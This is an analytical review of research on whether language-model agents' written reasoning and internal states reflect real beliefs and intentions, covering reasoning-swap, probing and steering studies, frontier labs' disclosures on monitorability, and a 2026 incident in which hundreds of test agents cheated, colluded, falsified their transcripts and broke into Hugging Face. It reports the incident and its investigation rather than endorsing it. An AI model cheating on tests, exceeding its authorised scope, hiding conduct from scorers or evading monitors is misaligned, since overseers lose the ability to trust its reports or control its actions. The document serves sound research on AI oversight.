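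For the swap, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, and had each model write reasoning for both. With the reasoning written for the locked history, neither model moved the locked file. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. These numbers are lower partly because moving that file wasn't always the next step. With the same reasoning and an unlocked file, the models moved it in 45 and 41 pairs, so the history made almost no difference.

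Qwen3-8B also followed the swapped text when the file's lock had switched since the start. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. Swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, however. Its own reasoning cut the number of times it moved a locked file from 98 to 7 in 303 pairs, and the swap raised this only to 12. Its reasoning rarely led it to move the file in either case.

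In a smaller edit, the researchers changed only the sentences about whether the file was locked, and the agent's decision to move it changed in just one pair. The command seems to depend much more on what the text concludes the agent should do than on the stated premises. The swap therefore links the written conclusion to the action, but leaves open whether the written premises led to that conclusion.

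Another of their experiments provides some evidence about that step. They added an announcement that a file's lock had switched, which made a note the agent had written earlier false. They scored how far the agent's moves changed in the right direction, where 0 means no overall change and 1 means the moves always changed correctly. Fresh reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. Writing reasoning helped the agents act on the new fact, but they often still failed to.

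The grid-world experiments also showed that text can redirect an action. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-20b reasoning from a different decision and made it choose immediately, it assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched that reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to its original move. Editing its activations near the end of the reasoning was much less effective. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector did.

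But text can change an action without giving a reason for it. The same researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it was less than 70% confident in its first choice, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when it was at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. When a model follows a bare assertion, the text causes its action, but the model hasn't derived that action from an end and a fact.

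### Why harder tasks may depend more on the text

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether written reasoning matters more as tasks get harder. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its written solution (for example, by changing a 2 to a 7) and deleted everything after it. They then had the model continue from the altered step and checked whether its final answer was now wrong.

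For the open model Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on a general knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. Without interference, the model's accuracy on these tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively.

The type of error also differed between the tests, so Jia and Mu compared two types of error on an easy and a hard kind of maths:

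| Inserted error | School maths problems | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| A misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types did more damage on the harder task. Human checks suggest that the original figures overstate the effect on the reasoning puzzles. In a random sample of those cases, people judged that the model had followed the error 24% of the time, compared with 44% under the paper's own labels. They found 15% on the knowledge test and none on school maths, so the order of the three tasks stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise, from 12.4% to 62.8% and 65.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, whose training focused on reasoning, was less regular, with 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%.

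These experiments test answers to questions, not agents' actions. Nor does a model's recovery from an error prove that it ignored its text. In some recoveries, the model writes that the problem gives 3, not 7, so it had read the faulty step and rejected it. Someone who finds a wrong date in her notes and corrects it is reasoning well, and on Broome's account reasoning requires this openness to correction. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recoveries from explicit corrections using a language model as judge, but the share it labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

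The difficulty of the choice could explain why Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict tool calls so early, while Mouseli and Moayedi found that actions depended on the text. A model might settle an easy choice while reading the prompt but need written reasoning to make a hard one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so testing this explanation would require applying both methods to the same choices.

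### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Even when writing reasoning improves an agent's actions, the text may not describe how the agent chose them. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for driving models, which take in camera images, write reasoning and plan a path. They call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects the process that selected the path. For example, a model may write that a fallen tree blocks its lane and that the next lane is clear, and then change lanes. If that reasoning is faithful, the model should stay in its lane when someone removes the tree from the image.

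One experiment used 200 scenes to compare a driving model called Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where a human annotator judged its reasoning no better or worse. So better driving didn't reliably come with better reasoning.

One way to look for unfaithful reasoning is to check whether the scene, each written step and the path are consistent with one another. Foutter and colleagues argue that if a model computes its path entirely through the written steps, a perfect judge will always find all three consistent. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model could choose its path in some other way and still write steps that are consistent with it. Like the form check, this test covers only whether the steps would justify the action. An inconsistency suggests that something went wrong, but consistency can't show that the steps caused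 the action.

They used such checks as a reward in training their own driving model. On recordings from Germany, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths. Their model's path errors were about 4% larger than the other model's.

They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's planned path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes and its reasoning in 12, but the two both responded and matched in only five. For Alpamayo, this happened in about three. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, which is a difference of about two scenes. Another model they tested wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up.

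### Evidence on frontier models

The steering, swap and error-insertion experiments described here used open models with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters. Young's hint tests included larger open models, as did the training by Hase and Potts, which used models with up to 235 billion parameters. The leading companies share their models' raw reasoning with outsiders only in limited cases, so most evidence about their strongest models comes from the companies themselves.

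Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by October 2026. They think companies should test for three kinds of unfaithfulness. A model may write a justification for an answer it has already reached, which researchers can detect by planting hints. It may need to generate text to compute the answer even though the words don't describe the computation, which researchers can test by altering or removing the text. Or it may encode hidden information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the text should lower the model's performance. None of the three companies reports a full set of these tests.

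The clearest warning concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this model's reasoning is substantially less informative to monitors than that of earlier models, and the model can complete many more tasks without written reasoning. The system card also suggests that its reasoning is less faithful in some situations. OpenAI adds that its evidence of the model's ability to evade monitors comes largely from tests that instruct it to do so, and that it has found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text.

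Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning in Claude models, though less in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind doesn't regularly report tests of faithfulness. It describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but says the model's reasoning is still readable and informative.

Most of these disclosures concern how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour from an agent's written reasoning, not whether the reasoning caused the behaviour. A monitor could catch an agent even if the agent had settled on its plan before writing about it. In OpenAI's tests of several models, monitors did better when the models wrote longer reasoning, but that could be because longer text contains more clues.

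If Jia and Mu's pattern holds for larger models, a task that a small model has to reason through in writing may be easy enough for a frontier model to do without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's wider range of tasks without written reasoning also suggests this. Registering someone for a conference is probably one of the easier tasks for such a model. If its written reasoning has no effect on the submission, the model may still have inferred in its activations that it should submit the form.

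## Measurements of beliefs and intentions inside models

An inference that an agent never writes down would have to happen in its activations. Researchers can read and change activations, but they first need to know what to look for. *Intention-like representations in language models?*, a preprint by the philosopher Iwan Williams, lists what to look for in the case of intentions. Williams explained the list in an interview with the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

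### Five features of intention

Williams takes five features from the philosophical literature, relying heavily on Bratman for the last two.

| Feature | In a person who intends to attend a conference |
|---|---|
| Directive function | The intention leads her to change the world to fit it, for example by registering |
| Distance in time | The conference can be next summer or this afternoon |
| Abstraction | The intention can leave details open, such as how she will travel |
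| Commitment | It settles a conflict between desires, and she doesn't reopen the question without a reason |
| Planning | She looks for ways to get there and rules out other plans for the same dates |

Williams doesn't offer the list as a definition. A state might have some of the features and lack others, so he doubts there is a simple answer to whether language models have intentions. He applies the list to two kinds of representation that researchers had already found.

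The first is the function vector. Suppose a prompt reads "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". A language model will usually continue with "bad", although the prompt never mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the model's activations that represents such a task. They identified a few attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) that contributed most to the right answers. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, then added the averages together to get the function vector. When they added the vector for opposites to the model's activations on a prompt containing only the word "common", the model answered "rare". Other vectors made models translate words or name a country's capital.

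The second kind comes from Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Part of its activations represented "rabbit" before it generated any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the representation influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Anthropic calls such a representation an output feature because it promotes a particular output.

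### How the two candidates compare with intentions

Williams finds fairly strong evidence for three of the five features. The vector for opposites is abstract, since it doesn't specify any particular word. The output features concern words some distance ahead, which Friedman and Duede (2026) put at ten tokens or more in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. There are also signs of planning. In Claude, a feature for rhyming with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and other suitable words, much as having an end leads a person to think of means.

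Both candidates also seem to direct behaviour, but Williams sees two complications. First, some philosophers think a state's function depends on its history, so that the heart's function is to pump blood partly because natural selection kept hearts that did so. In the first stage of training, a language model only predicts text that already exists. Training may have kept the "rabbit" feature because it helped to predict other people's poems, in which case directing the model's own writing is a useful side effect rather than the feature's function. This worry is weaker for models that have also trained on text they generated. Second, a model generates nothing while it processes a prompt. If an agent reads a log of someone else's registration, an active feature for registering may only represent what happened.

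The candidate intentions do worst on commitment. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together at the end of Claude's first line, and both influenced what followed. Because software picks each word partly at random, the same prompt may lead to "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on others. Williams concludes that these features bias a model towards an outcome without committing it to one.

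Friedman and Duede object that people also keep a Plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out Plan A. The conference-goer might book a refundable hotel room in case the organisers reject her talk. This shows that a person can intend one thing while keeping an alternative active. But she will turn to Plan B only if something goes wrong with Plan A, whereas a random choice of word can switch a model from "rabbit" to "habit" when nothing has gone wrong. For the comparison to work, researchers would have to show that the model keeps one rhyme in reserve until the other becomes unsuitable.

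Commitment also requires stability over time. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors tend to work only if researchers take them from the colon just before an answer. The model therefore seems to form this representation from the examples in the prompt when it needs it, rather than keep it active throughout. That doesn't rule out an intention, since Broome's shopper has a plan for a Thursday in August even when not thinking about it. But if the same thing happens in an agent, the stability of its plans may come from the text in its prompt, in which case deleting that text would remove the plans.

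### Steering a planned word

Anthropic's evidence for planning consisted of a few examples from one closed model. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model represents a later word, or a property of it such as its rhyme, before reaching it. In backward planning, that representation affects the words leading up to the later word.

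They steered models from one rhyme to another by adding the difference between a model's average activations for the two. This was the method used in the tool-call experiments, except that they added the difference at only one position, the end of a couplet's first line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "night". When steered, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering.

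To test backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. It still produced the planned rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have been leading up to it. Tests with questions gave a similar result. When the expected answer was "an eye", steering towards "heart" at the end of the question made the model use "an" less and "a" more. All 23 models showed this kind of shift, even though the article comes before the noun.

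Choosing "a" because the answer will be "heart" is a very small example of fitting a means to an end. The experiment is also a kind of basing check, because changing the represented end changed the choice of means. According to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), information about later text may be mere anticipation, so the evidence for planning is stronger if an intervention changes both the later word and the words that prepare for it.

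However, some of the steering may have changed a premise rather than a plan. If a vector added at the word "wing" makes the model treat it as a word like "light", the model will look for a different rhyme as it normally would. This is less likely when researchers steer at the line break after the word, but steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads seem to carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. Copying their outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets.

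### Maps and plans in a grid world

An agent's ends and premises are usually more complicated than a rhyme. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to walk to a goal square on a grid with walls. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b and received the whole grid as text.

The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to how well the agent did. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the grids with doors would have thought that the agent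 wanted the key just as a means of opening the door.

Next, they trained a probe to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The resulting map was about 75% accurate before the model reasoned, and it usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

The decoded map lets researchers check whether the agent's moves follow from its apparent beliefs, which a validator like VAL can't do. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were the best available according to the map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the map.

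These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two of the four moves are often equally good, so even a wrong map would make many mistakes look sensible. The real grid also accounted for about 87% of the agent's moves on average across grid sizes, more than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

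A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once, so it couldn't use one predicted move to predict the next. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the agent's reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards. With the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell to about 60% after reasoning. One explanation is that reasoning replaces general information about the grid with information about what to do next.

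### Defining the belief-action gap

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* builds on this work and uses the same model. It measures how well each action fits the agent's estimated beliefs and values. The agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a single nine-by-nine grid. Across 3,194 decisions, the researchers compared the move the agent made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to choose straight away.

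They estimated its beliefs with probes for its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining the probes' predictions gives a probability for each possible state of the task. To estimate its values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from choices to the values that would make those choices likely. Their version assumes that the chance of a move depends on the value g of the state it leads to:

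P(a) = exp(g(a)) / Σ exp(g(a′))

Here a is one move, and the sum covers all four possible moves. If two moves lead to states worth 2 and 1, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the first as the second.

The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent loses by not choosing the best action under its estimated beliefs:

R = max E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

E is the average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by their estimated probabilities. The move the agent chose is a, and the maximum is over all four moves. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in square A and a 20% chance that it is in square B, and only two moves are worth considering.

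| Move | Value if in A | Value if in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |

If the agent moves right, the gap is 4.0 − 2.4 = 1.6. If it moves up, the gap is zero, even if the agent is really in square B and the move achieves nothing. The gap therefore measures how badly an action fits the agent's premises, whether or not those premises are true.

The researchers distinguish this from the expected value an agent loses by not knowing its position. An agent that knew its position would go up in A and right in B, for an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, which is 0.8 more than the best single move gives.

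### What the smaller gap means

After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the value of knowing the true state rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the decoded beliefs had become less certain. The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without making the beliefs more precise.

Another explanation is that the probes worked less well after reasoning. They found the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, and the share of predictions within one square of the truth fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. Some information remained, since guessing among the 39 open squares would find the exact square 2.6% of the time.

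Blurred beliefs can shrink the gap even when the agent's move and values stay the same. Suppose the agent in the example still moves right, but the probes now give only a 60% chance that it is in A. Moving up is then worth 3.0 and moving right 2.8, so the gap drops from 1.6 to 0.2. The value of knowing its position doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. Both changes are in the same direction as in the study. The gap also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in cases where every probe's best guess was right, but the probes were less certain in those cases too. Computing the gap for randomly chosen moves would show how much of the fall comes from the blurring.

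The estimated values are also doubtful. The value model predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among the four moves would get 25%. Before reasoning, the agent chose some moves much more often than others, so always guessing the most common one might have done better than 29.2%. If the value model can barely predict what the agent does, a gap between its recommendation and the agent's move may come from an error in the value model. The researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, which makes the two gaps harder to compare.

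The method is also somewhat circular, because the researchers inferred the agent's values from its moves and then used those values to judge its moves. They reduced this problem by testing the value model's predictions on states it hadn't trained on. But an agent that consistently chose badly could still appear to value the results of its choices.

The study gives more direct examples of a gap between information and action. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked it about the same grid. Three cases are very few, and because the researchers asked in a separate run, the model may not have worked out the answer when it chose the move.

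### When preferences settle

The researchers also measured when the agent settled on a move. They interrupted its reasoning at multiple points, made it choose each time, and found the earliest point after which its preferred move never changed. The median was 49% of the way through the text. When the agent explicitly stated its choice, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by a margin of about 500 tokens.

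In this task, unlike in the tool-call experiments, the eventual choice was hard to predict from the prompt alone. Before any reasoning, the model gave the move it would finally make an average probability of 34%, compared with 25% if it had treated all four moves equally. By the last quarter of the reasoning text, the average was 92%. Choosing a move based on several facts about a grid may take more reasoning than choosing whether to use a tool.

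The researchers call the point where the preference settles "commitment", but this matches only part of what Williams means by the word. They can identify that point only by looking back over the whole text. When the agent gave its preferred move a probability above 90%, it still switched later in 8.9% of cases. A single sentence recommending another move could also change its choice, and its choices tended to follow reasoning transplanted from a different decision, so it was easier to redirect than someone who had made a firm decision would be.

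An early preference also doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning was unnecessary. Before the preference settled, 68% of the sentences described the grid and 25% worked on the solution. Afterwards, 29% described the grid and 45% worked on the solution. The agent might have been checking a promising move, as a person who likes a hotel checks how far it is from the conference. Researchers could test whether this checking mattered by introducing a problem with the preferred move and seeing whether the agent noticed it.

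Changes in the agent's answers about the grid explain few of the changes in its preferred move. In the decisions where the researchers also asked about the grid, the preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer switched between right and wrong at the same time in only 14 of those cases. Every answer stayed right in 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a worse one. This suggests that many mistakes came from how the agent used facts it could report. But the researchers asked about only six facts, so the agent may have been wrong about something else, such as its distance from the goal.

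### Readable information and used information

A probe can read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe may also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the intended information, and a powerful enough probe can find patterns in noise.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe reads from its activations. It broke the activations down into many separate features and compared those that mattered most to the probe with those that most affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Altering features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, while altering features that mattered to both changed both. A probe can therefore draw on some information that the model uses and some that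 it doesn't, and the probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining probes with steering as a stronger test than either alone. In the belief-action study, a probe on tokens near the end of the reasoning could predict fairly well how decided the agent was, but steering at those tokens failed to control the agent's move. Replacing the model's entire activations there with activations from another decision redirected the move in 20.8% of cases.

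But a failed intervention doesn't prove that the information is unused. A model may use information that it stores in several places, so changing one copy has little effect. Arghal and colleagues could change the agent's actions by replacing activations only when they did so in every layer at once, and only at certain positions. Sometimes the method itself doesn't work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that all 400 attempts to steer a model to a different answer failed, even at the point where it gave its answer. The same method therefore couldn't show whether earlier signals affected the answer. Swapping whole activations often changed which answer the model mentioned next in its reasoning, but hardly ever its final answer. A signal that looks like a decision may therefore concern only what the model is about to write.

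If an agent registers its user for a conference, a probe that detects "the conference requires registration" inside the model would be some evidence that the agent passes the premise check. To pass the basing check, the agent should also stop submitting the registration when that information is removed, but not when an unrelated fact of similar size is removed.

### Why internal evidence needs behavioural evidence

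Friedman and Duede argue that even very good access to a model's activations wouldn't be enough to identify its mental states, partly because different states can look alike internally. Besides believing something, a person can accept it for practical purposes, as an organiser does when she orders chairs on the assumption that everyone will come. Both states can guide action, but we would tell them apart by changing what is at stake. An organiser who merely accepts that everyone will come may stop doing so if each unused chair costs her £100, but raising the cost wouldn't change what she believes. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

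The argument draws on an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish produce electrical fields to find objects in the dark, and they adjust these fields when another fish interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They did not learn that prey produce narrower signals until they watched fish catch prey. When they applied such signals, they discovered a separate filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Similarly, someone who studies an agent on only one grid may never see what some of its internal states do.

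Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin by varying the prompts, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, and observing how its behaviour changes. They accept internal measurements too, but expect them to be the smaller part of the explanation. That ranking is harder to defend than the claim that behavioural evidence is necessary, because looking inside a model can rule out explanations that its behaviour leaves open, such as that it is a giant lookup table.

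Williams's list suggests a test that combines the two kinds of evidence. A developer could look for an internal state that persists after a registration attempt fails and keeps the conference agent from making conflicting plans. The developer could then remove that state and check whether the agent stops trying to register and accepts a trip for the same dates. The experiments on rhymes and grids each cover part of this test, but none tracks a single state through both an obstacle and a conflicting plan.

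## Motives assigned in investigations and in court

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators couldn't rerun most of these agents or look inside them, so they had to work out the agents' motives from messages and transcripts.

### Accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. According to the test's creators, about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of these took part in the attack.

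Early reports said that the agents wanted the answers. Willison (2026), for example, wrote on 22 July that the model had broken in to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found instead that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined two of its staff for the investigation.

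The agents had already found a way to produce the flag for any task without attacking anything, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up this check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* therefore describes the attack as an attempt to conceal a cheat that had already worked.

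METR's account and iTnews's are compatible because they answer different questions in a series of "Why?" questions like Anscombe's. On METR's account, the agents broke in to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate in order to pass. The early reports give a different answer to the first "Why?".

### What records METR had

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They traced 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to agents in those transcripts, so they had a nearly complete record of who had written what.

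They were less sure about motives. There was far too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It labelled every reason for joining that it found in an agent's reasoning:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
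| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two reasons. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that it had no time to check the labels carefully and that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want the record of another attempt to copy the solution or to see what the scorer had accepted.

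GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. LessWrong forum readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* also objected that OpenAI had set the scope and could redact the report. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

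### The three checks applied to the motive

METR's account has the form of a practical inference for some agents, but not all. Suppose an agent wants to pass the test, and believes that a scorer will read its transcript and that Hugging Face may hold records of earlier attempts. Breaking in is then a way to find out what the scorer looks for. But METR reports that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting.

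The argument also fails if the agent's ends include staying within its instructions. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These are poor reasons for breaking into another company's systems, but the agent did write down premises and a conclusion.

The premise check tests whether the agents had the belief and the end that METR attributes to them. There is good evidence for the belief. The agents had the means to produce the flags within hours, yet they spent days looking for ways round the supposed check on their method. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags, because they thought a flag in the transcript would count against them, and they put a lot of effort into falsifying their transcripts. Very little of this makes sense if they thought a correct flag was enough.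 The belief wasn't unreasonable either. The instructions stated that agents would fail if they used another method, and one LessWrong reader pointed out that ExploitGym's public code does include such a check.

The end is less clear. Some agents kept working after concluding that their task was impossible. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, they could no longer have intended to complete the task as set, but they could still have intended to get a pass. Other agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the rest. One had a very large budget left but decided it was rational to give up its own chance of success, which was already close to zero. Its end seems to have been the group's success more than its own.

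The evidence is weakest for the basing check, because it comes mostly from the agents' written reasoning. METR searched for agents trying to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. That makes deliberate deception less likely, but written reasoning can be wrong about what caused an action even when it isn't meant to deceive.

A direct test would be to run the same agents again and tell some of them that the scorer looks only at the flag. If these agents still joined the attack, a wish to understand the scorer couldn't be the whole explanation. METR couldn't do this because, after the attack, OpenAI had shut down the model that about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal research prototype. Someone could still run the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the result might not apply to the prototype.

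One part of the record comes close to testing this. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. It sent other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which is what we would expect if the possible connection was its reason for taking part. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

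### Other explanations

Several combinations of beliefs and goals could have produced the same attack. The agents may have wanted solutions, as the early reports said. METR's main argument against this is that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to try to steal a solution. This argument applies only to the agents that had given up on finding one.

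Many agents may instead have joined because others had. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part once one agent had shown that a break-in was possible. METR found that agents often took on work for the group without much thought about whether it would help with their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that treated other agents' messages as instructions could still have reasoned, like the employee sent to a conference, but its end would have come from the message, not from a wish to understand the scorer.

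Training could also have given the agents a habit of seeking access to any system they could reach. An agent with this habit might join the attack anyway, and write about the scorer because the messages it had just read were full of references to it. Such an agent would resemble the grid-world agent that picked up a key when there was no door to open.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If the false belief caused the attack, telling agents how the scoring works might prevent another one. If agents were following one another, cutting off their communication would help more. A trained habit would probably need different training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigations into how such motives arise from training and deployment. In this case, the agreement with OpenAI excluded the question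 of how the behaviour arose in training.

### Counting cheating without a motive

Testers can avoid most of these problems by counting what agents do. For example, a December 2026 tracker from Gray Swan, an AI security company, counts cheating by behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations.

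A count like this is useful whatever the agents' motives were. AISI points out that if an agent completes a difficult task by exploiting a loophole, its score doesn't show that it has the ability the test was meant to measure. That is true whether the agent wanted a high score, misunderstood the rules or followed a habit from training. People can also use counts to compare models on the same tasks and to estimate how often a model will cheat on similar ones.

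Counts of how often an agent cheats are less useful for predicting its behaviour when the tasks change than when they stay the same. Suppose two agents each cheat in 5 runs out of 100. One misunderstands an ambiguous rule, while the other breaks rules whenever it expects to get away with it. Rewriting the rule should stop only the first agent, and removing the monitoring would probably make only the second cheat more often. A tester could check this by counting how often each agent cheats under each condition. Those counts would provide evidence about motive, much as Ward and colleagues infer intentions from changes in behaviour.

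Anyone counting cases of cheating still has to consider intentions, because somebody has to decide what the task allowed. AISI writes of models that pursue a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and "unintended" here refers to the intentions of the people who set the task. An agent that finds and uses an answer key may be cheating in one test and doing good research in another.

Some labels also suggest a motive even when the evidence is only behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts 25 incidents that involve both overreach and deception by the agent, and in everyday use "deception" implies trying to mislead someone. It also counts five incidents in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. A reader can check this second description against a log without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

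### Whose knowledge counts in a contract between programs

Courts sometimes have to consider states of mind, because a legal rule may depend on what somebody knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied one such rule to trades between computer programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using automated software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own program that had been supplying most of the exchange's orders, so the program could no longer get prices from other exchanges. The exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software was offering ether at about 10 bitcoins each, roughly 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about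 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The price came from Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had written almost all of its software. The software normally worked out its prices from other people's orders and couldn't run if there were too few, so Boonen had given it a fixed price of 10 bitcoins to fall back on.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake. As *Algorithmic contracts* explains, a contract is void at common law if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows this. But nobody at B2C2 was involved when the software made the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

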